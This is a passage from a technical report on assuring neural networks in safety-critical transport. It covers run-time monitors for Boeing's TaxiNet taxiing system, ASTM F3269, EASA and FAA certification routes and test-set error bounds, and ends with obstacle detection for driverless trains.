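### How late the monitor can act

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. It is not enough for the aircraft to be within its limits at the moment of switching. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

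They call the states that obey the limits now the *constraint set*. The *safe set*, S, is a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves once it is inside, provided that a suitable controller is in charge. If x(t) is the state at time t, then:

if x(t₀) is in S, x(t) is in S for every later time t

For a taxiing aircraft, the calculation can be short. Suppose the aircraft can move 10 metres sideways from the centreline before a wheel leaves the taxiway. In the worst case, it drifts sideways at 1.5 metres per second. The monitor and switch take half a second to act, and the backup then needs another 3 metres to stop the drift. The monitor must act by:

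10 − (1.5 × 0.5) − 3 = 6.25 metres

If it waits until 7 metres, the aircraft is still on the taxiway at that moment but stops 10.75 metres from the centreline, with a wheel on the grass. The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Case | Room to the edge | Drift before the switch | Recovery | Measurement error | Act by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 m | 0.75 m | 3 m | 0 | 6.25 m |
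| Position may be wrong by 1 m | 10 m | 0.75 m | 3 m | 1 m | 5.25 m |
| Half the speed | 10 m | 0.38 m | 0.75 m | 0 | 8.87 m |
| Narrower taxiway | 5 m | 0.75 m | 3 m | 0 | 1.25 m |

The third row assumes the same heading and braking force, so halving the speed halves the drift and cuts the recovery distance to a quarter. Slowing down is therefore a useful response when the monitor's output is uncertain. In the last row, an aircraft that normally wanders 1.5 metres from the centreline would keep stopping unnecessarily. Run-time assurance needs room between normal operation and the point where recovery is no longer possible, and some taxiways may not provide it.

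A fixed threshold has to allow for the worst drift at all times. The monitor can instead repeatedly predict where the aircraft would stop if the backup took over now, and switch when that point is too close to the edge. An aircraft moving parallel to the edge can then continue at a distance where one heading towards the edge would have to stop. Designers must also decide when to return control to the primary controller. If it resumed at the intervention threshold of 6.24 metres, the system could switch back and forth many times a minute, so the threshold for resuming must be well inside the one for intervening.

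### A rescue in an F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on American F-16 fighters in 2014, applies the same principle to a human pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Recorded warnings sounded in the cockpit, and an instructor in another aircraft shouted three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

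The backup did not need to determine why the pilot had stopped responding, just as a taxiing monitor would not need to determine why a network had misjudged an image. One rescue cannot show how often the system would fail. The conditions were also favourable, because the monitored limit was physical and a manoeuvre could restore safety as long as enough height remained.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

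The standards organisation ASTM International first published F3269, its standard for run-time assurance of unmanned aircraft, in 2017. The next edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), dropped "unmanned" from the title. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the usual process of showing, before software enters service, that it meets its requirements.

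F3269 calls the unproved controller a "complex function" and the backup a "recovery function". It adds an input manager, which checks data from unassured sources before the protective parts use them. Nagarajan and colleagues, writing while the standard's second edition was in ballot, explain that the protective parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. The standard therefore keeps the same level but applies it to simpler software. If a steering failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet level A.

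Designers must also show *coverage*, meaning that every condition in which the complex function may operate has a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. They must fill any gap or forbid operation in those conditions. For example, if one monitor needs daylight and the other needs GPS, the aircraft must not taxi at night beside a building that blocks the satellite signals.

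The examples in the draft show how much depends on the backup. A German cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, which is acceptable because the ground below is unpopulated. In an FAA specialist's example, the pilot is a second backup for a learning autopilot. Because of the 737 MAX accidents, a designer who relies on the pilot should have good evidence of how quickly pilots recognise the failure when several warnings sound at once.

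### TaxiNet without monitors

Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, shows why a camera-based controller needs protection. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A hand-written controller then uses these estimates to steer.

Boeing gave a version of TaxiNet to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, without telling them which images it had used for training. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran it more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Some runs began up to 8 metres away and at an angle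 of up to 30 degrees, so the researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied images | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on images spread more evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images from the runway's start and an intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

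These figures are worse than they would be for ordinary taxiing because the starting positions were difficult. But when Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft always met the requirement, so errors in those estimates caused every failure.

Some of the causes were easy to find. The network did poorly in the dim light of early morning, and the aircraft veered off where another runway crossed and interrupted the markings. The poor results on clear, bright afternoons were harder to explain until Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow appeared in the camera image shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance disappeared.

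Retraining removed the dependence on time of day. The network trained with extra images from the intersection improved there but did worse over the rest of the runway than the other retrained versions. In a separate trial, adding intersection images to an existing training set reduced the share of successful runs from 82 to 73 per cent. Fremont and colleagues considered even the best result far from good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

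### Four monitors and deliberately bad networks

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota to build a run-time assurance system around Boeing's taxiing platform. The US military research agency DARPA paid for part of the work. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes four monitors.

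| Monitor | Method | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's velocity over time to estimate its distance from the centreline | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the line with conventional edge and pattern detection | Replaces GPS when GPS is missing or less accurate, and corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier position | Takes over when both GPS and vision are unavailable |
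| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | Helps decide when the network may resume control |

A selector chooses the position monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would stop and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs matched them.

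To test the system, the engineers deliberately trained networks badly. One network was trained only on morning images and then steered at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the protection can handle a serious defect in the network, but not how often the protection fails, because Cofer presents individual runs and gives no figures for how often the aircraft left its limits with and without the monitors.

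Boeing has continued to work on automatic taxiing. Boeing (2025) reported that in early 2025 a Cessna taxied back and forth on a runway at a NASA facility with its pilots largely hands-off, while engineers sent it digital commands from a nearby trailer.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The network confidence monitor in the Collins system tries to recognise *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ from the data the network learned from. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, calls detecting such inputs an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing a network's performance on new data.

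But the network can read an unfamiliar image correctly and misread a familiar one. A related kind of monitor can also miss many errors. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard that checked activity inside TaxiNet for patterns associated with errors of more than one metre or five degrees. The guard accepted 82 per cent of 11,108 test images. The network chose the correct one of five positions across the taxiway for 66 per cent of the accepted images, compared with 62 per cent of all the images.

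The network's most dangerous mistake was placing an aircraft in the centre when it was actually near the edge. Before the guard was applied, the network did this for 303 of the 1,027 images taken in the two outermost zones, and the guard rejected only 80 of them. A monitor with a reliable, independent measurement of position would catch such errors regardless of the activity inside the network.

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the guard nevertheless made the whole system less likely to leave its limits. In their model, the system takes another image after each rejection and stops after a set number of rejections in a row. With a limit of three and independent images, it would stop on about one in 170 steering decisions. Real rejections would come in clusters, because a shadow that spoils one image will usually still be there in the next. The calculation also assumes that conditions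 in service match those in the test images, which is what a detector of unfamiliar inputs is supposed to check.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) aims to make such monitors more informative. It applies a method called SafeML to a network that recognises traffic signs for a simulated convoy of vehicles. SafeML measures how far the colour values of a new image would have to shift to match those of the training images, so an image that is uniformly ten brightness steps darker has a distance of ten. It then estimates how often ordinary training data would be at least as far away. If that estimate is 1 per cent or less in any of the three colour channels, SafeML flags the image, and the vehicle can fall back to a simpler form of cruise control.

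By design, that threshold will also flag at least about one ordinary image in 100. For a camera taking ten pictures a second, that means a false alarm roughly every ten seconds. The system could wait for ten flagged images in a row, but this would add about a second to the detection time. In the taxiing example, the aircraft could drift another 1.5 metres in that second, so the monitor would have to begin responding at 4.75 metres instead of 6.25. Comparing colours may also miss an unfamiliar object whose colours are ordinary.

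Another approach is to measure the conditions that make a network unreliable, such as fog, rain and poor light. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for a car that parks itself. They used hazard analysis to choose the conditions and had a program learn the safe limits from simulated drives. This gives engineers quantities they can measure and discuss, but learned limits can be strange enough to need an explanation. As printed, one rule puts the car outside its operational design domain at any speed above about 44 km/h, while another puts it inside above about 57 km/h in light enough rain, with the other conditions unchanged. If the rules are meant to apply in turn, the car is allowed to drive at 40 and 60 km/h but not at 50.

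A third design, for landing, makes more use of physical facts. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates runway features in the camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each location. The system then tests whether the detected features fit the known geometry of the runway. It adapts this test from satellite navigation, where a GPS receiver with more satellites than it needs can check whether all their signals fit a single position. If one runway corner is 12 pixels from where it should be given the others, but its estimated uncertainty is only 2 pixels, the mismatch indicates an error.

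This check is stronger than testing whether an image resembles the training data, because the runway's shape does not depend on that data. But it can miss correlated errors. If the network shifts every corner in the same way, the corners may perfectly match a view of the runway from the wrong position. The estimated uncertainties can also be too small in conditions absent from training.

For these reasons, detecting unfamiliar inputs works better as an early warning than as the final safeguard. Collins used it this way, to help decide when the network could resume control after the aircraft had slowed or stopped.

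### When the monitor and the network fail together

Goodloe cautions in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that run-time checking protects a system only if engineers can trust the checker. The main difficulty in the Collins design is keeping the monitors independent of the network and of each other.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses a runway excursion to illustrate the hazards of automatic taxiing, and lists obscured centreline markings as one of two causes. The network and the computer vision monitor both use those markings, so dirt, snow or an intersection could cause errors in both at the same time. Clearly visible markings can also cause failures. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), one simulated aircraft ran off the runway under TaxiNet's control but stayed on when the researchers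 covered a runway marking in the images.

The GPS monitor does not use the camera directly, but its position estimate needs correction from the vision monitor because small velocity errors add up. An error of 5 centimetres per second becomes 3 metres after a minute. If the vision monitor mistakes another painted line for the centreline and reports high confidence, its error can pass to the GPS position and then to the inertial monitor, which starts from the best earlier estimate. All three monitors could then agree on the wrong position, even though they are based on different physics.

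This is a common-cause failure. If one dangerous network error in 100 has a cause that also makes the monitors fail, the aircraft leaves the taxiway at a rate of at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, instead of the 10⁻⁷ calculated earlier. Improving the backup or the switch would not help. The designers would need a position source that relies on neither the camera nor the paint, such as GPS accurate enough to measure position directly.

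An aircraft with an accurate independent position could steer by it and do without the network, and sometimes that would be the better design. But a monitor can be useful with a less precise measurement than the controller needs, because it only has to keep the aircraft from the edge, while the controller has to keep it close to the centreline. The monitor can also call for a stop when its measurements become unreliable, whereas a controller that did so often would be of little use. Cofer raises the related concern that engineers may not always be able to build a monitor and backup that are simpler to verify than the learned component.

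Stopping is not always safe either. An aircraft halted on a taxiway delays others, but one halted on an active runway may be in the path of an aircraft about to land. This is one reason Collins tried to minimise unnecessary stops. Above a certain speed during take-off, an aircraft can no longer stop on the remaining runway, so a backup that only brakes becomes dangerous. On landing, the backup would have to climb away and try again, which requires much more software than applying the brakes.

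Even with a perfect position measurement and a safe place to stop, the monitor protects only against the hazard its designers chose. Neither GPS nor an inertial sensor can detect a fuel truck parked on the centreline, so an aircraft could stay within the monitor's position limits and still hit the truck.

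## The first approval routes for neural networks in aircraft

A monitor can limit the harm a neural network does, but a regulator must still decide whether to approve the network for use in aircraft. Much of the usual evidence for aircraft software is unavailable, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, and tests that activate every neuron show very little. The FAA and EASA agree on the problem, but the FAA started by working through a low-risk product with its manufacturer, while EASA started by writing general guidance.

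### An adviser that suggests a cruising level

The product was Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best cruise altitude. That altitude depends on factors including the aircraft's weight and the wind, and usually rises as the aircraft burns fuel. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (a Collins employee), Collins used a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing.

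The function was not new. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told a conference panel that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" and that the company had worked with the FAA for more than a year (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

The network only recommends an altitude, and the pilot decides whether to use it. If the suggested level is too low, the aircraft burns extra fuel. If it is too high, the crew can compare it with the aircraft's performance data, and air traffic control must approve any altitude change. The function therefore received DAL D, the level for software whose failure would have at most a minor effect.

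Classifying the cruise-level adviser at level D also avoided the hardest technical problem. DO-178C only requires structural coverage and traceability down to the code at level C and above, and Collins Aerospace (2023) had described both as useless for neural networks.

Collins gave the FAA a white paper as evidence. The paper described the network's structure, purpose and operational design domain, and explained where the training data came from, how engineers prepared them and how they trained the network. It also gave test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins could presumably use the conventional algorithm to get the right answer for any test input, which most developers of camera systems cannot do.

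The FAA accepted this approach in an issue paper, a document that records how an applicant may show compliance when existing methods are not sufficient. The paper covers this network and applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network was a small part of a larger program.

The network does not learn on the aircraft. Ford described it as frozen: "Same input, same output every time." This makes its behaviour repeatable, including its errors. If the network gives bad advice for a certain combination of weight and wind, it will do so in every aircraft that encounters that combination.

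So far, the case shows that a manufacturer and a regulator can agree on what evidence to use at level D, although an issue paper does not approve a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that the project showed that new machine-learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes", but they report no approved equipment, and neither Collins nor the FAA appears to have announced any since.

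### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's main concept is *learning assurance*, planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Developers must also show that the network performs well on new inputs (generalisation) and that small disturbances do not disrupt it (robustness). EASA set out its objectives in Issue 02 of a concept paper in March 2024 and described them as a first set rather than definitive guidance.

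Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. The table applies the process to a hypothetical network that reads signs beside runways and taxiways.

| Step | What the developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Work out the effect of each failure and set the assurance level | A misread sign could send the aircraft onto the wrong taxiway |
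| 2. Requirements for the network | Set the required performance and the operational design domain | Read 99 per cent of signs correctly from 50 metres, by day, in dry weather or rain |
| 3. Data | Collect, label and check examples, then divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing | Keep some airports out of the training set |
| 4. Training | Choose a structure, train the network and record how they did it | Save the settings and the exact version of the data |
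| 5. Verification of the trained network | Test it on independent data, including disturbed inputs | Add glare and dirt on the lens |
| 6. Implementation | Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer | Store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 |
| 7. Integration | Test the converted network inside the whole system | Check that the crew sees the sign's meaning in time to act |

Steps 2 to 5 form the first V, and steps 6 and 7 are part of the second. Rounding during the conversion in step 6 can change the network's answer, so the developers must show separately that the conversion has not made the network worse. For example, if the trained network scores one sign at 0.501 and another at 0.499, a tiny change in the scores can reverse the choice. If the developers later change the aircraft's computer, they must work out which parts of the evidence to repeat.

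The records in steps 3 and 4 let an engineer trace each version of the network to its data and training run, although the engineer still cannot say which requirement a weight serves. If the network confuses two signs, the engineer can check the data for wrong labels or missing examples. This helps to explain a known error, but it may not reveal one that nobody has noticed.

### What EASA would accept

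EASA sorts AI systems into three levels by how much they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the DAL, which depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be.

EASA will at first accept only networks at DAL C or D, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Developers must train these networks before installation, using supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. EASA does not allow a network to keep learning in service, because each change to the weights would produce an untested network. Manufacturers may retrain a network on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

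These limits are not yet part of binding rules. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which would set detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

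In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards for its actions) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic). It explores how developers might assure such systems but does not permit them to install one.

EASA can already consider individual applications under special conditions. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. A summary that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved systems. More ambitious uses may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect a Level 2 system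 to be approved before 2035.

### A joint standard that is still a draft

Manufacturers want one standard that both regulators accept, just as both accept DO-178C for conventional software. In 2019, two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed a committee to write one. The document is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the planned first edition of the standard, which covers supervised learning with no learning in service, up to DAL C, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. It excludes information security and human factors. Developers must still begin with a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment leads to DAL A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, has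 not agreed on guidance for those two levels.

The first ballot on ED-324 ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

EASA had worried that the standard would come too late to support its rules, and the delay makes that more likely. Without a common method, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. The AIA, an American industry association, wants regulators to recognise each other's safety findings so that a company can design in one jurisdiction and sell everywhere.

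### How much a test set can prove

One of EASA's objectives asks for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how often the network will be wrong on inputs it has never seen. The simplest kind uses a test set that played no part in training. If the network makes errors on some share of n test images, then with confidence 1 − δ:

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The square-root term allows for the chance that the test images are easier than average. With 100,000 images and 99 per cent confidence (δ = 0.01), ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. Dividing by 200,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0048, or about half a percentage point. At that confidence level, a network that misreads 1 per cent of the test images therefore has a true error rate of no more than about 1.5 per cent.

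If the network makes no errors, the engineers can use a tighter limit, ln(1/δ) / n. This is the same formula used for failure-free test hours, with images in place of hours.

| Test images | Margin in the general formula | Limit on the error rate after a test without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 million | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
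| 1 billion | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

These are rates per image, whereas aviation sets its limits per flight hour. A camera that takes one picture a second takes 3,600 an hour. Even after 100,000 images without an error, the engineers could rule out only error rates above about one every six hours. An error on a single image need not cause a failure, because the system can compare that image with the ones before and after it. But the limit for a major failure is about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic failure must be 10,000 times rarer.

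The formula also assumes that the test images are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as real operation. Consecutive frames from a few flights are so alike that 100,000 of them may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent images. A test set with no foggy images doesn't measure how the network performs in fog.

Developers can also make a test set less reliable by using it too often. Suppose they try 1,000 networks on the same 100,000 images and keep the best. That network may have scored well by chance, so the margin has to hold for all 1,000. Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000/δ) raises the margin from 0.48 to 0.76 percentage points.

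The same reasoning shows why results on the training data prove little. Training in effect selects one network from all those its weights could represent. A very small network with 2,300 weights of 32 bits each has 2⁷³⁶⁰⁰ possible versions. With 180,000 training images, a margin that holds for every version is about 38 percentage points. More refined bounds account for how training works, but a separate test set is usually a much simpler basis for a claim.

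### Making up the difference in the design

No realistic test set can be used to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the rest of the system has to make the network's errors less harmful. Collins did this by giving the network a task in which a wrong answer does little harm. For a more dangerous task, an independent monitor can limit the harm, for example by measuring the aircraft's distance from the centreline by other means.

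A third possibility is to use two dissimilar networks as redundant channels. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to meet level C in a system that recognises airport signs. The same group had already shown how a network for this task could comply with level D.

As with any redundant channels, common causes of failure limit the benefit of a second network. Suppose that each network misreads one sign in 100, and that the system reports nothing when they disagree. If the second network also misreads a tenth of the signs that the first misreads, perhaps because neither had seen a badly worn sign in training, both will be wrong on one sign in 1,000, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if they failed independently. The engineers need a test set to measure that rate directly, and the limits in the table apply to the pair as they do to one network.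 To claim more than those limits allow, the engineers need a good reason to expect independence, and different network structures are a weak reason if both networks learned from the same photographs.

### The trained network or the way it was made

The FAA has a further objection to the draft standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it considers the document too concerned with the development process and not enough with the network that goes into the aircraft. It expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the finished network and show that it meets them:

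- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much a small change in the input changes the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Developers usually start training from random weights, so two runs with the same data and settings can produce different networks. The two may have identical development records and equal test scores, yet respond differently to a sign half covered in snow. A reviewer can read conventional code and may notice errors that the development process missed, but nobody can review a network's weights in that way.

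But tests on the finished network cannot show whether the test data resemble real operation. To judge that, an assessor needs to know where and when the engineers collected the data, and what they discarded. The committee also describes its draft as performance-based, and the draft includes verification of both the trained and the installed network. The dispute is therefore mainly about emphasis. The FAA seems right to put the finished network first, provided that it also examines the history of the data. Neither kind of evidence removes the statistical limits that make levels A and B so difficult.

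### A runway-alignment system at level A

In July 2026, the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which studies how a developer might argue that a neural network meets the highest design assurance level, DAL A. The researchers work for GE companies, and their report is not FAA policy. The system is hypothetical, and they chose it from four candidates using a scoring scheme that weighted publishability nine times as heavily as safety criticality. The report is therefore best read as a test of how to make such an argument.

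The system keeps an aircraft's nose aligned with the centre of the runway after touchdown. It has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, and each feeds a separate perception unit. An input filter in each unit rejects images unlike the training data. A neural network then estimates the same distance and angle as TaxiNet. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues classed both a loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, so the system falls under level A.

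Their safety argument uses the three *Overarching Properties*, all of which a product must have. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as an alternative way to show compliance for software that does not fit existing standards.

| Property | Meaning | In the runway system |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour | The requirements cover all the conditions in which the aircraft may land |
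| Correctness | The product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions | The installed network is accurate enough on images that its developers never used |
| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect | Nothing else the network has learned can steer the aircraft off the runway |

Each property has a set of premises, and developers must support every one with evidence. They can still use DO-178C and the other existing standards for conventional parts of the aircraft.

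Innocuity is the hardest to show. In conventional code, an engineer can find a leftover routine and remove it, but nobody can identify the unnecessary part of a network. Paul and colleagues instead require developers to identify every way in which the network and its filter could contribute to an unacceptable effect, and to counter each one with a requirement, either on the network and filter or on the equipment that receives their output. If the list is complete, no harmful part remains. They admit that completeness is hard to prove for such a system, so their argument could miss a hazard in the same way as a fault tree with a missing branch.

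Two example requirements from Paul and colleagues show how much work remains. The first requires the training data to include every known natural variation that can affect the output, which does not cover variations nobody knows about. The second requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If all three networks make the same error, perhaps because they all mistake a repaired strip of tarmac for the centreline, the system will announce nothing. In the version without a human who can take over, an announcement would also not steer the aircraft. Paul and colleagues present the three units as a simple illustration and do not claim that this arrangement is sufficient.

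The network was even simpler than the design suggests. Its creators trained it on about 179,000 flight-simulator images, all from a camera on the right wing of one aircraft on one runway. They reduced each image to 8 by 16 pixels. In tests on about 26,000 more images, the squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. The images came from a public collection made for research on taxiing, so the results provide little evidence of how the network would perform during a high-speed landing or with the other two cameras.

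The study therefore provides a structure for an argument, with examples of how to connect an error in a network to a hazard for the aircraft, but not the evidence that a level A approval would need. Its open questions include how to estimate a network's probability of failure, how to test whether data are representative and how to detect failures during operation. Without an estimate of the probability of failure, engineers cannot complete the usual calculation for a catastrophic failure. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the report of a three-year project that ended in 2024, also concludes that assurance methods and certification need significant advances.

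### The pilots' objection to opaque systems

In statements quoted by Halldale, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if people cannot understand or track how they reach their outputs. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other system, and humans to remain the only decision-makers. It also warns that an AI system outside its operational design domain may invent an answer without alerting the user.

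In its reply in the same article, EASA relies mainly on limits. It would restrict how critical an AI system's function may be, forbid learning in service and require operators to watch for declining performance. It also requires *explainability*, which means giving people the information they need about how a system produces its results. Engineers and investigators must be able to trace a fault, and pilots must be able to understand an output and its limitations. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that where nobody can fully understand a network's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk. Unlike the ECA, EASA would therefore accept some opacity.

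Ford responds that pilots care whether a function works and warns them when it fails, not whether it uses a neural network. This is partly convincing, since pilots do not read conventional code either. But engineers do, and they sometimes find failure modes that no test revealed. Explanations of a network's answer can be less useful to pilots than a reliable warning that the network is outside its domain, because highlighting the pixels behind an answer does not show whether it is right. However, current detectors of unfamiliar inputs miss many errors.

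If regulators took the demand for identical standards literally, neural networks could perform only functions at level D or below, because they cannot provide the traceability that DO-178C requires from level C upwards. EASA wants the same level of safety but allows different evidence for it. That is reasonable at level C if the evidence is equally strong, but no approved product has yet tested whether it is.

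The disagreement between EASA and the FAA about AI's authority is harder to settle. EASA's Level 2 already includes automatic decisions under human oversight, and its latest concept paper considers flights with no person present to intervene. EASA calls the Level 2 relationship "human-AI teaming". The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* rejects such language and says AI "cannot be a copilot", because treating software as a colleague obscures who is responsible. Under the roadmap, the designer and maintainer are normally accountable.

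Keeping the pilot in charge does not by itself make a system safe, as the 737 MAX accidents showed. EASA likewise writes in its paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A pilot has several minutes to question a strange cruising level, but may have only a second or two to react if a network misjudges the centreline just after touchdown.

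## Detecting obstacles from driverless trains

Collins Aerospace chose a task for its neural network in which a wrong answer mostly wastes fuel. A company that wants to run driverless trains on ordinary lines cannot start with such a low-risk task, because some system must watch the track ahead. If a learned component does this, it could miss a person on the rails.

### Closed lines and open lines

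Some metros, including line 14 in Paris, have run without drivers for decades without using learned components. The signalling sets how far and how fast each train may go, and conventional software starts and stops it. Nobody has to watch the track ahead, because tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people and objects off it. Honolulu already has a fully automated line. Mcmurray (2026) reports in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* that Los Angeles wants to build one and that officials in Washington have advanced a plan that could let computers fully control one of the city's subways.

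Railways describe such systems by *grade of automation* (GoA). The table follows the definitions in *Safe.trAIn*, an article by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS.

| Grade | Who does what |
|---|---|
| GoA 0 | The driver drives by sight without automatic help |
| GoA 1 | The driver drives, and equipment can intervene, for example by braking |
| GoA 2 | The train drives itself between stops; the driver starts it and operates the doors |
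| GoA 3 | There is no driver; an attendant operates the doors and can take over |
| GoA 4 | There are no operating staff on board; a control centre can intervene |

An ordinary railway has level crossings and long stretches of open boundary, so obstacles can get onto the track. At GoA 2 the driver watches for them, but at GoA 3 and 4 equipment has to detect them. Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains in Australia cross open country, but few people live there.

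A train cannot steer round an obstacle. CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, a summary of an EU research project, notes that it can avoid a collision only by stopping, so it must detect the obstacle from beyond its stopping distance. If a train travels at speed v, takes two seconds to react and then slows by 0.7 metres per second every second, that distance is:

2v + v² / (2 × 0.7)

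| Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 110 m |
| 100 km/h | 610 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,500 m |

### The detector that safe.trAIn designed

From January 2022 to March 2025, the German project safe.trAIn worked out how to argue that a learned obstacle detector is safe enough for a regional train at GoA 4. Siemens led the 16 partners, three of them inspection companies, with funding from the German government. The partners aimed to produce a prototype and an example safety case, not a finished product.

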